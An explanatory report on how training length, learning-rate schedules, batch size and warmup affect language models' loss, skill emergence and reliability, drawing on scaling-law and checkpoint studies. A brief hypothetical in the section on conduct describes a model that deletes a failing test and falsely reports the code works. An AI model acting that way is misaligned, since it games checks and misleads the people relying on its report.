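# How Training Duration and Schedule Affect the Reliability and Capability Gaps of AI Models

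## Training stages, schedules and what counts as a gap

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training sets the model's parameters (or weights), the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what it writes. Training a large model takes weeks or months on costly hardware, so its developer must decide how long to train, how to pace the training, and how much time to leave for testing before release. The finished model may lack a skill that people would expect from its other skills. It may also solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, or complete a task in a way that nobody authorised. Developers look for such faults before release, and researchers have tried to find out how far the length and schedule of training account for them.

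### One training run from start to finish

Most developers publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a 32-billion-parameter model stage by stage.

The first stage, pretraining, ran through about 5.5 trillion tokens of text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the loss measures how far those probabilities were from the real text:

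loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token i, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. A loss of 1 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the correct tokens was about 0.37. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody has to label the text, because the next token is already there to check the prediction against.

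After each batch of tokens, the training software calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes that change. Each round is called a step, and the learning rate sets how far the parameters move in a step. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained for 1.1 million steps of about 20 million tokens each, or 21.9 trillion tokens in total.

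The K2 team saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, about every 250 steps. Checkpoints let engineers resume after a crash or go back when the loss suddenly jumps. The team returned to a checkpoint before the latest one 40 times while training the largest of the six models. Checkpoints also let researchers test a model as it was earlier in training.

Olmo 3's pretraining ended with two short phases that kept the next-token objective but changed the training text. The first, midtraining, used a 100-billion-token mix rich in mathematics, code and question answering. The second used another 100 billion tokens to extend the length of document the model could handle. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing a document but not yet much use as an assistant.

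Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model further on examples of the answers it should give. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it answers, those examples included the reasoning. That version then went through preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces attempts, a grader scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics or programming, the grader can be a program that compares the answer with a known solution or checks whether the code works.

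Other developers order the stages differently. For its 375-billion-parameter flagship, the K2 team trained five RL specialists, including one for search and one for tool use. It then merged their weights into a single model, tested that model, and ran a final round of SFT.

### Two schedules for the learning rate

Developers raise the learning rate from near zero over the first few thousand steps, because large changes to the weights at the start can destabilise the run. Towards the end they lower it again, which is called learning-rate decay. This decay affects the finished model enough that researchers have run experiments on it alone.

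For years the usual schedule was the cosine. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the standard formula, which comes to this if t counts the steps after warmup and T is the planned number of them:

rate(t) = r_min + ½ × (r_max − r_min) × (1 + cos(πt/T))

The cosine formula for the learning rate includes T, the planned length of the run, so the developer must decide when the run will end before calculating the rate for any step. With the common choice of a final rate at 10% of the peak, the rate is 55% of the peak halfway through the run and about 19% after four fifths of it. A run stopped halfway therefore ends with a rate more than five times the planned final one. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that continuing past T is also difficult, because the rate is by then generally too low for much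 further progress, and raising it again causes jumps in the loss from which training recovers slowly.

The alternative is warmup-stable-decay (WSD), in which the learning rate climbs to its peak, stays there for most of the run, and falls in a short final phase. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls WSD the emerging standard for pretraining and puts the decay in the last 10 to 20% of steps. The schedule doesn't depend on the run's total length until the decay begins, so the developer can wait until then to choose it.

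Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) chose this schedule for the Japanese model family in *LLM-jp-4* because they wanted to be able to change the token budget partway through a long training programme. During the first phase of training their 8-billion-parameter model, they forked branches from the main run and decayed the learning rate to zero on each, finishing at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. The main run could continue at the peak rate. Each branch produced a completed model of a different training length, and all of them shared the same early history.

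A training run has a truncated schedule if it stops before its planned learning-rate decay is complete. To recognize this from outside, one has to know when the developer planned the decay. Five of the six K2-Horizon models were still at their peak learning rate on the last step of pretraining, although their runs had not been cut short. The team averaged the last few checkpoints, which acts as a kind of decay, and then lowered the rate explicitly during midtraining.

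### Twenty tokens per parameter

The best-known guidance on how long to train a model comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Pretraining takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N here is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must trade model size against run length. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, to find the split between parameters and tokens that gave the lowest loss. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 205 billion for one with 10 billion.

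*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why the compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters barely changes as compute budgets grow. Loss falls as either parameters or tokens increase, and the exponents that describe the two declines are nearly equal, so the optimal numbers of parameters and tokens grow at nearly the same rate.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had given quite different advice, recommending that a tenfold increase in computation go into a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the schedule. Kaplan's group had used one schedule length for every model and taken losses from partway through the runs. A model partway through a long cosine schedule has a higher loss than one that has completed a short schedule on the same number of tokens, so this method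 made short runs look worse than they were. To test their own advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task they measured.

Developers soon stopped using the ratio as a working rule. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that Meta trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B far beyond it. The last column below is simple division.

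| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 1.8 trillion | about 260 | Springer and colleagues |
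| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 | Springer and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | about 170 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 21.9 trillion | about 3,100 | *K2-Horizon* |

Developers exceed the ratio on purpose because it minimises only the compute used for training, and a smaller model needs less compute every time someone uses it. For some recent designs, the ratio of tokens to parameters can be calculated in two ways. The K2-Horizon flagship has about 376 billion parameters but uses only 24 billion of them for any one token, so its 15.1 trillion training tokens come to about 40 per parameter counting all parameters, or about 640 counting only those used for each token.

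A model is undertrained if its developer stopped while more training of the same kind would still clearly improve it. Hoffmann and colleagues called GPT-3's generation of models undertrained in a related sense, meaning that a smaller model trained on more tokens would have done better with the same computation. A model is overtrained if its pretraining went past the compute-optimal number of tokens for its size, which does not by itself mean that the model got worse. A model trained on 1,900 tokens per parameter can be both overtrained and undertrained if it was still improving when its developer stopped. Springer and colleagues use a separate term, "catastrophic overtraining", for cases in which longer pretraining leaves a model worse after fine-tuning or some other later modification.

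### Four meanings of "rushed"

People who call a model rushed may have any of four things in mind, and the consequences differ.

The developer may have planned a shorter run, with fewer tokens or steps, and completed its schedule. This can happen at any stage, since SFT and RL each have their own length. For instance, the K2 team used 250 billion tokens of SFT for its 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models and 330 billion for its flagship.

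Alternatively, the developer may have truncated the schedule. LLM-jp-4 shows how this differs from a short run. It had two versions at about 4.2 trillion tokens. The one on the main run still had its learning rate at the peak, while the one at the end of a branch had completed its decay, so only the branch version was a finished model.

A third possibility is that the developer did the same training in less calendar time by using more hardware. The main part of Olmo 3's pretraining took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024. That is roughly 40,700 GPU-days, which 2,048 GPUs would complete in about 20 days if the work divided perfectly. With the same tokens in the same order on the same schedule, there would be no reason to expect a worse model. In practice, speeding up a run can change the training itself, because more hardware favours larger batches, and larger batches mean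 fewer steps for the same tokens. In trials for LLM-jp-4, batches of 256 text sequences gave better results per token than batches of 512. Liu and colleagues still used 512, because the smaller batch did not make efficient use of the GPUs they planned to run on. Calendar time can also overstate the amount of training, since crashes and repeated stretches of training lengthen a run without adding to its token count.

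Finally, the developer may have tested less afterwards. If training is over, less testing affects only what the developer knows about the model, not its weights. But developers also test between stages, and the results can change later training and therefore the released model. When the K2 team tested its merged flagship, it found weaknesses such as trouble with unfamiliar formats in the software that runs agents, and it aimed the last round of SFT at them.

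### Capability, reliability and conduct

A capability gap is a skill that a model lacks, or one that is much weaker than its other skills would suggest. A small model that is poor at everything has no gap in this sense. By its developers' account, the K2-Horizon flagship has a gap in expert-level scientific reasoning, its main weakness, although it ranked first or second on most coding and agentic benchmarks in a comparison with four other open models.

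Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a model performs, as distinct from its average success rate. Two models can each score 50% on a set of problems but differ in reliability. One might solve the same half every time, while the other has an even chance on every problem at every attempt. Given ten tries at each problem, the second model will solve practically all of them at least once, so it has the skills the set requires. Yet it has only about a one in a thousand chance of getting any given problem right ten times in a row. Because average scores don't capture this difference, researchers have devised separate measures of reliability.

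Conduct is how a model behaves while doing a task, including whether it stays within what the user authorised and truthfully reports what it did. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix code that fails a test, and the model deletes the test and reports that the code works. The model may be able to fix the code. It may also delete the test every time, in which case its behaviour is consistent but its conduct is at fault.

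### The question and the evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether shortened, truncated or very long training produces models that are uneven in what they can do, unreliable, or poor in their conduct, and on how developers look for such faults before release. Scaling laws, which are equations fitted to many training runs, predict a model's average loss but not its separate skills. Researchers can use saved checkpoints to find when each skill appeared in a run, but the learning rate usually differs between checkpoints, which complicates the comparison, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge about their own checkpoint tests. Controlled experiments can remove that complication, but mostly in models far smaller than the ones people use. Measurements of released models cover the systems in actual use, but the people who take the measurements seldom know how long the developer trained the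 model or on what schedule. Developers have this information, but the results they publish from their own tests mostly lack independent verification. Case reports of particular releases come closest to what people mean by a rushed model, but they are the hardest to interpret because releases differ in so many other ways.

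## What scaling laws predict for a shortened run

A developer can use a scaling law to estimate how much higher a model's loss would have been after a shorter run, without training the model again. The best-known law covers runs that completed their schedules, and a later one also covers runs that stopped partway.

### Half the tokens

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with an equation of three terms:

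L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, since no model can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size. The third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text, and it is the only term that changes when a developer shortens the run.

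Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from a published scatter plot, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had published fitted these points badly. Part of the trouble was rounding. The rest, as the original team confirmed, was that their fitting program had itself stopped too early. The new estimate is:

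L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters, it gives the following losses.

| Training tokens | E | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.458 | 2.633 |

Halving the run raises the loss by 0.103, or about 4%, so the geometric mean probability the model assigns to the correct token falls from about 8.0% to 7.2%.

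Although the standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of the estimate, B and β can shift together without changing the curve much over the range of the data. With the original constants, where B is 411, the same halving raises the predicted loss by 0.104. The two fits differ far more in the split they imply between parameters and tokens for a large compute budget. For a model like Chinchilla, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while those of Besiroglu and colleagues imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used.

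Halving D always multiplies the data term by about 1.29, so the loss rises more when that term is larger. If the same 1-billion-parameter model were stopped at 1 trillion tokens instead of the planned 2 trillion, the formula predicts that its loss would be only 0.019 higher. This is a large extrapolation, since the runs behind the law used at most 500 billion tokens. If the law holds at that scale, halving a heavily overtrained run raises average loss much less than halving a compute-optimal one.

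The law probably predicts too low a loss for extremely short runs. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar amounts of computation, and nobody has explained why.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that most newer equations extend the Chinchilla equation. Some fit better. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla equation had more than twice the error of a newer law when both predicted losses at token counts outside the fitted range.

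### Stopping before the decay

The figure of 2.633 applies to a completed run planned for 10 billion tokens. A run planned for 20 billion tokens but stopped halfway has processed the same amount of text, but its learning rate is still high, and the loss law has no term for the learning rate.

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed an equation for the loss at any step s of a run:

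L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

S₁ = Σ ηᵢ

S₂ = Σᵢ Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) × λ^(i−k), for k up to i and i up to s

Here ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i. S₁, the forward area, is the sum of the learning rates so far, which is the area under the learning-rate curve. It roughly measures how far training has moved the parameters. S₂, the annealing area, grows when the learning rate falls. Each drop adds its full size to S₂ at the step where it happens, then a slightly smaller amount at each later step, because λ is 0.999. A drop therefore takes a few thousand steps to have its full effect. Tissue and colleagues included this delay because they had observed that the loss kept following its earlier trend for a while after the learning rate changed direction. They ruled out the optimizer's own momentum as the cause but did not identify the actual one.

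They compare training to going down a slide while swinging between its walls. A high learning rate gets the model further down but keeps the swings wide. Lowering the rate narrows the swings, and the loss drops quickly.

For a model with 594 million parameters, not counting its embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers), and a peak learning rate of 0.0002, they obtained:

L(s) = 2.628 + 0.429 × S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 × S₂

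The table applies this formula to four runs that each stop after 60,000 steps, or 240 billion tokens at 4 million tokens a step.

| Schedule | S₁ | S₂ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, no decay yet | 12.0 | 0 | 2.737 |
| Cosine planned for 120,000 steps, stopped halfway | 9.8 | 0.097 | 2.710 |
| Cosine planned for 60,000 steps, completed | 6.0 | 0.200 | 2.706 |
| Constant rate, then linear decay to zero over the last 12,000 steps | 10.8 | 0.183 | 2.669 |

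The first and last runs differ by 0.069 in loss after the same number of tokens. The formula implies that the run at a constant learning rate would need roughly 364,000 steps, about six times as many, to reach 2.669 without any decay. Its loss at step 60,000 therefore makes it look much less trained than it is. Another 12,000 steps with a falling rate would remove the deficit, bringing the loss to about 2.656.

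The predicted losses of the two cosine runs are too close to rank. They differ by less than the formula's average error, which was about 0.2% when Tissue and colleagues used it to predict 60,000-step runs on schedules it had not been fitted to. The unfinished cosine has had less decay but has also spent more time at high rates, and in this example the two effects nearly cancel. In much shorter runs, decay can raise the loss. At 10,000 steps the formula predicts a loss of 2.921 for the constant rate and 2.978 for a completed cosine, because the parameters move too little when the rate falls so early. Tissue and colleagues also saw constant rates do better than cosines in some of their own short runs.

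Their equation also fitted the published loss curves of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, so it can describe large models too. It covers only pretraining, and they left SFT and RL to future work.

### Matching the schedule to the run

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* trained models on cosine schedules of several lengths and compared them at the same step counts. At each count, the best model was the one whose cosine ended there. A possible explanation from Tissue and colleagues' equation is that a cosine longer than the run leaves the decay incomplete, while a shorter one lowers the learning rate too soon and makes S₁ small.

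The same team then replaced the cosine with a constant learning rate followed by a short decay. In a 210-million-parameter model, a linear decay to zero over the last 20% of steps gave almost exactly the loss of the best cosine, at several run lengths. Longer decays added little. On a run of 200,000 steps, even a decay over the last 5% nearly matched the cosine when the rate fell steeply at first and then flattened out. The result held for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, which averaged 46.20 on a set of benchmarks with the short linear decay and 46.26 with the cosine. At 8 billion parameters, the team could run only one brief comparison, on 12 billion tokens, and the losses again matched.

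A developer who may have to stop early loses very little by choosing a constant learning rate, provided there is time to decay it before stopping. If there isn't, averaging the weights of recent checkpoints recovers part of the lost performance with no extra training, though it never recovered all of it in these experiments.

These results complicate Hoffmann and colleagues' claim that unfinished schedules were partly to blame for the bad advice from Kaplan's group. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* cites two other studies from 2024, by Porian and colleagues and by Pearce and Song, which concluded that the missing decay was not the cause. A researcher can find the right ratio of tokens to parameters with a constant learning rate, although the models will have higher losses than they would with decay.

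A schedule can also fail to match the run by accident. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters for 2,000 steps. A diffusion language model fills in masked tokens across a whole passage, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. They did not set a maximum number of steps, so the training software used its default budget of a trillion tokens. At 49,152 tokens a step, the schedule was 20,345,053 steps long, with warmup over the first 20,345. When training ended at step 2,000, the learning rate was still rising and had reached only 9.83% of its peak.

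In other runs the team set the schedule length to 2,000 steps, so the learning rate peaked after two steps and completed its decay. The sum of the learning rates over all steps was about ten times higher in these runs than in the ones that stopped during warmup, although both kinds lasted 2,000 steps and used the same batch size. In a third set of experiments, on an 8-billion-parameter model, the schedule was 20,000 steps long and training again stopped at 2,000, with the rate at 98.0% of its peak.

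Zhang and colleagues disclose all this, and it does not undermine their main result, because the two training methods compared in that result used the same schedule. They warn that the half-billion-parameter checkpoints from the two schedules are not interchangeable, although an outsider would have described both as "2,000 steps of fine-tuning."

### How long the warmup should be

Developers usually set the warmup either to a fixed number of steps or to a fixed share of the run. These rules give different warmups when a run is shortened, so the developer has to know which to use. Topollai and Choromanska found in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (September 2026) that the right choice depends on the peak learning rate. They trained models of 60, 100 and 350 million parameters with many combinations of peak rate and warmup, keeping the rate constant after warmup.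 The table gives the best warmup they measured in the smallest model, in steps.

| Peak learning rate | 8,000-step run | 32,000-step run | 128,000-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 256 | 256 | 768 |
| 0.005 | 768 | 4,000 | 30,000 |

Their explanation relies on the loss rising steeply in some directions around its minimum and gently in others. In their simplified model, a step at learning rate η multiplies the remaining error in a direction of curvature h by (1 − ηh)². In a steep direction where ηh is 1.9 at the peak rate, each step overshoots the minimum and lands almost as high on the far side, removing only 19% of the error. At half the peak rate, ηh is 0.95 and a single step removes more than 99%. In a gentle direction where ηh is 0.01 at the peak rate, a full-rate step removes 2% of the error and a half-rate step removes 1%. Warmup therefore slows progress in the gentle directions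 but removes error that steps at the peak rate would leave in the steep ones.

The delay caused by a long warmup matters less as training goes on, while the benefit of the error it removed remains. In the experiments, a run with a long warmup could trail one with a short warmup and overtake it well after both warmups had ended. So a developer who plans a long run at a high peak rate, uses a long warmup to suit it and then cuts the run short may stop before the warmup's benefit outweighs the delay.

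The gains from choosing a better warmup are modest. Topollai and Choromanska used short runs to predict the best warmup for a 100-million-parameter model trained for a million steps. At the highest peak learning rate they tried, they predicted from the first 50,000 steps that the best warmup would be about 451,000 steps, nearly half the run. That warmup gave a loss of 3.303, compared with 3.314 when warmup took a tenth of the run and 3.322 when it took 1,000 steps. At the lowest peak rate, a warmup of about 800 steps did no better than the standard 1,000. Leaving out learning-rate decay doesn't seem to have misled them. When they added decay to runs of the same model, the best warmup stayed the same in 22 of 30 comparisons and was longer in the other eight.

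### Finishing sooner with more hardware

A developer in a hurry may keep the token budget and buy more hardware, which favours larger batches and so fewer steps. McCandlish and colleagues studied how far this can go in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), which introduced the critical batch size. Their rule relates the number of steps S that a model needs to reach some chosen loss to the amount of data E that it needs:

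(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest steps that could reach that loss, using very large batches, and E_min is the least data that could reach it, using very small ones. No run can achieve both minimums. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min, and a run that uses it takes twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum data. Both ratios are then 2, so the equation becomes (2 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 1.

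| Batch size | Steps to reach the loss | Data to reach the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of critical | 5 × S_min | 1.25 × E_min |
| Critical | 2 × S_min | 2 × E_min |
| Four times critical | 1.25 × S_min | 5 × E_min |

Suppose S_min is 50,000 steps and E_min is 50 billion tokens. The critical batch size is then 1 million tokens, and training with it takes 100,000 steps and 100 billion tokens. With batches four times as large, the model needs 62,500 steps but 250 billion tokens, which takes two and a half times the computation. If the developer has enough hardware to keep the time per step unchanged, the run takes 37.5% less time. A developer who switches to the larger batch but still stops at 100 billion tokens ends up with a higher loss.

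*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports a test of this trade. A run with large batches throughout took 75% fewer steps than the small-batch run but finished with a higher loss. A third run, which started with small batches and enlarged them during training, took 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run and finished with a loss 0.0053 lower. Large batches evidently raise the final loss when used early in training, which fits McCandlish and colleagues' observation that the critical batch size can change considerably during a run.

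The critical batch size also depends on the length of the run. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from a 2024 study by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, which puts the critical batch at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. This gives about 1.6 million tokens for a 20-billion-token run and 1.15 million for a 10-billion-token run. If each run uses its own critical batch, the shorter one takes about 69% as many steps as the longer one, so halving the tokens saves less than a third of the time.

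It is uncertain how well the rule applies to current practice. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found a similar minimum number of steps in a different family of models, below which no batch size reached the target loss. But *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that the rule breaks down during the constant-rate phase of the warmup-stable-decay schedule. The rule implies that a larger batch always needs more data to reach a given loss. In those experiments, the loss curves for different batch sizes crossed, so the batch size that needed less data at one point in the run needed more later. A developer using that schedule can't safely choose a batch size from an early comparison.

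### What an average hides

All of these formulas predict a single number, the average loss over every token in a body of test text. In the first example, halving the run raised this average by 0.103. That increase could come from predicting every token slightly worse, or equally from a loss 2.05 higher on 5% of tokens and no change on the rest. A loss 2.05 higher would make the correct token nearly eight times less likely. If the affected 5% were the steps of a calculation, the model would have a serious capability gap, while a model with the same average loss that was slightly worse on every token might have none.

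A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better benchmark scores. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, ending the cosine schedules at zero instead of 10% of the peak learning rate improved the loss, but the 1-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score fell slightly, from 46.26 to 45.88. Some benchmark scores improved abruptly when the decay began, as the loss did, but others did not. The loss also doesn't measure any effect of decay on later fine-tuning, which some experiments suggest may be harmful. A model may acquire some skills only late in pretraining, so the same rise in average loss could leave it missing one of those skills or none, depending on where the run stopped.

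## Which skills saved checkpoints show arriving late

Testing a training run's checkpoints in order can show which skills a model acquires late. Few laboratories publish enough checkpoints for outsiders to do this. Much of the evidence comes from the Allen Institute's OLMo models and from Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. The Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on 300 billion tokens.

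### Dating a skill

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 small tasks for *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* Of these, 53 are simple, such as turning "run" into "running". The other 38 are composite tasks that chain simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". An answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly.

They defined a skill's point of emergence as the first checkpoint at which accuracy exceeds a fixed threshold θ:

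t* = the smallest t for which accuracy(t) > θ

In their main analysis, θ was 80%. They also tried a relative threshold, which a model passes when it reaches some fraction of its own best score on the task. The two definitions can put the same skill at very different points in training. If a model's best translation score is 10%, it passes a threshold of half its best score at 5%, when it still gets 19 out of 20 words wrong.

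The dates are approximate under either definition. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints per model, so they could not tell which of two skills came first if both appeared between the same two checkpoints. Some tasks also had very few questions. Basic arithmetic had ten, so a model needed nine correct answers to exceed 80%, and one lucky answer could change the date.

### From copying to arithmetic

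The hypothesis Liu and colleagues set out to test, which they call the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, is that skills emerge in much the same order in different models and that composite skills follow the simple ones they depend on. They studied nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The order they found runs roughly like this:

| Place in the order | Kind of task | Example | Answer |
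|---|---|---|---|
| First | Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Early | Simple pronouns | Alice told Bob that she would be late. Who is "she"? | Alice |
| Early | Changing case | b | B |
| Middle | Word forms | run | running |
| Later | Translation | hello | bonjour |
| Late | Arithmetic in several steps | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 | 28 |
| Usually never | Changing a word, then reversing it | AFGHANISTAN, in lower case and backwards | natsinahgfa |

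Liu and colleagues compared the orders in which models learned skills using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They added a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B, for this comparison, and the correlation across the 45 pairs averaged 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.93. Two 7-billion-parameter models from the same project, one trained largely on ordinary text and the other with a lot of code, had a correlation of 0.87. The average was still 0.79 when a score had to stay above 80% for three consecutive checkpoints, so lucky answers don't explain much of the agreement.

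With relative thresholds, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and some pairs were close to zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that a fixed threshold marks when a model can actually do the task, while a relative one depends on how good the model eventually becomes. Their method may also have raised the correlations somewhat. Tasks that a model never solved tied for last place in its order, so some of the agreement may come from tasks too hard for nearly all the models.

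The second part of the hypothesis had less support. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than the simple tasks it was built from. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in three cases, all of which involved finding the first letter of a word or phrase, it emerged before both. Models can evidently learn a task before they learn the skills a person would consider prerequisites for it.

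Liu and colleagues' tests covered at most the first trillion tokens of each model's training. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 had a pretraining set of about 5.9 trillion tokens, so every skill they could date in that model appeared within about the first sixth of the run. Stopping halfway would have risked only the skills still missing after a trillion tokens, and the study gives no dates for those.

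Liu and colleagues propose using their tasks to monitor a run for skills that are behind schedule. They also found a way to estimate a composite skill's progress without testing it at each checkpoint. For every task, they averaged the model's internal activations at the point where it was about to answer, using only prompts it answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages had similar learning curves. From these similarities and the other tasks' curves, they predicted the curve of a left-out composite task, explaining 68 to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. The predictions were less accurate when they used only simple tasks. Because the method requires some correct answers, it can't describe a skill that the model has not acquired at all.

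### Grammar before stable word meaning

In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues tested grammar more closely in Pythia and OLMo 3. They wrote roughly 30 sentence openings, each with a right and a wrong ending, such as "I love" followed by "books." or "book." At each checkpoint, they calculated the probability of both endings. They also compared each target word's embedding, the numbers that represent the word, with its embedding in the final checkpoint.

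| | Pythia (300 billion tokens) | OLMo 3 7B (5.9 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the right word form levels off | 1 to 10 billion tokens | 10 to 100 billion tokens |
| Word embeddings settle | after 100 billion tokens | about 2 trillion tokens |

By the end of training, the models preferred the right form by a factor of about 30 to 35 on average. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models learn grammar before stable word meanings.

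They also report that grammar begins to develop in Pythia by about 100 million tokens, or about step 48 of 143,000, but that estimate is probably too early. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that at this stage Pythia models are only learning how common each word is, and largely ignore the context. They begin to use context after about step 256, or half a billion tokens. Before that, the probability of correct endings could be rising simply because the model has learned which words are common.

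The date for meaning is also doubtful because an embedding can stop changing without representing the word well, and embeddings change less as the learning rate falls. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured how far Pythia's internal representations moved between checkpoints. The movement roughly followed the learning-rate schedule, peaking at around step 2,000, when warmup ended, and then declining. In both columns of the table, the embeddings settled about a third of the way through the training text, although OLMo 3 had by then processed some 20 times as many tokens as Pythia. If settling depended only on how much text a model had processed, the two token counts should have been closer.

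Liu and colleagues provide better evidence for the order itself, because they tested what models could do and found that they learned word forms before translation. But some errors lasted to the end of training. Every Pythia model that Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested gave "my" a higher probability than "mine" after "This book is", probably because "is my" is so common. The models with 410 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters gave "happiness" a higher probability than "happy" after "Smiles indicate", but the one with 6.9 billion did not.

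The models did worst when they had to connect words, for example to find that "blue" goes with "print", "berry" and "bird". Pythia and OLMo 3 performed poorly on these puzzles and tended to favour words that often appear near the clues. Post-training may not help with every such weakness. In a preliminary test, instruction training had no effect on OLMo 2's preferences between word forms.

### The same run with a different seed

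A skill may be missing from a model because the run was short or because of chance. Every run starts from random weights and uses its training text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so researchers can repeat a run and change only the seed.

Van der Wal and colleagues added 45 training runs to five that already existed, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. Average scores on multiple-choice tests were similar across seeds and changed similarly during training. Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, were outliers. Their loss jumped suddenly during training and their test scores dropped.

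Measurements of the weights showed that these two runs had left the usual path long before their scores fell, which might have given a developer early warning. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps to predict its final score reliably from such measurements.

Saved checkpoints also show that models can lose skills during training. At every size except 410 million parameters, accuracy on some tests fell at some point between steps 10,000 and 100,000. It fell most in the smallest models, probably because their internal representations have too few dimensions for the range of next words they must predict. Stopping training earlier would have improved these models' accuracy on those tests.

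Zhao, Qin and colleagues found a less orderly pattern in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two groups. Some models could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed, although models of the same size differed only in their random seed.

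A second experiment used Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models. Repeating full pretraining would have been too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, 80 times for each setting, and trained each copy further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The half-billion-parameter model gave these results:

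| Share of exam questions in the training text | Result across 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All near or above 25% |

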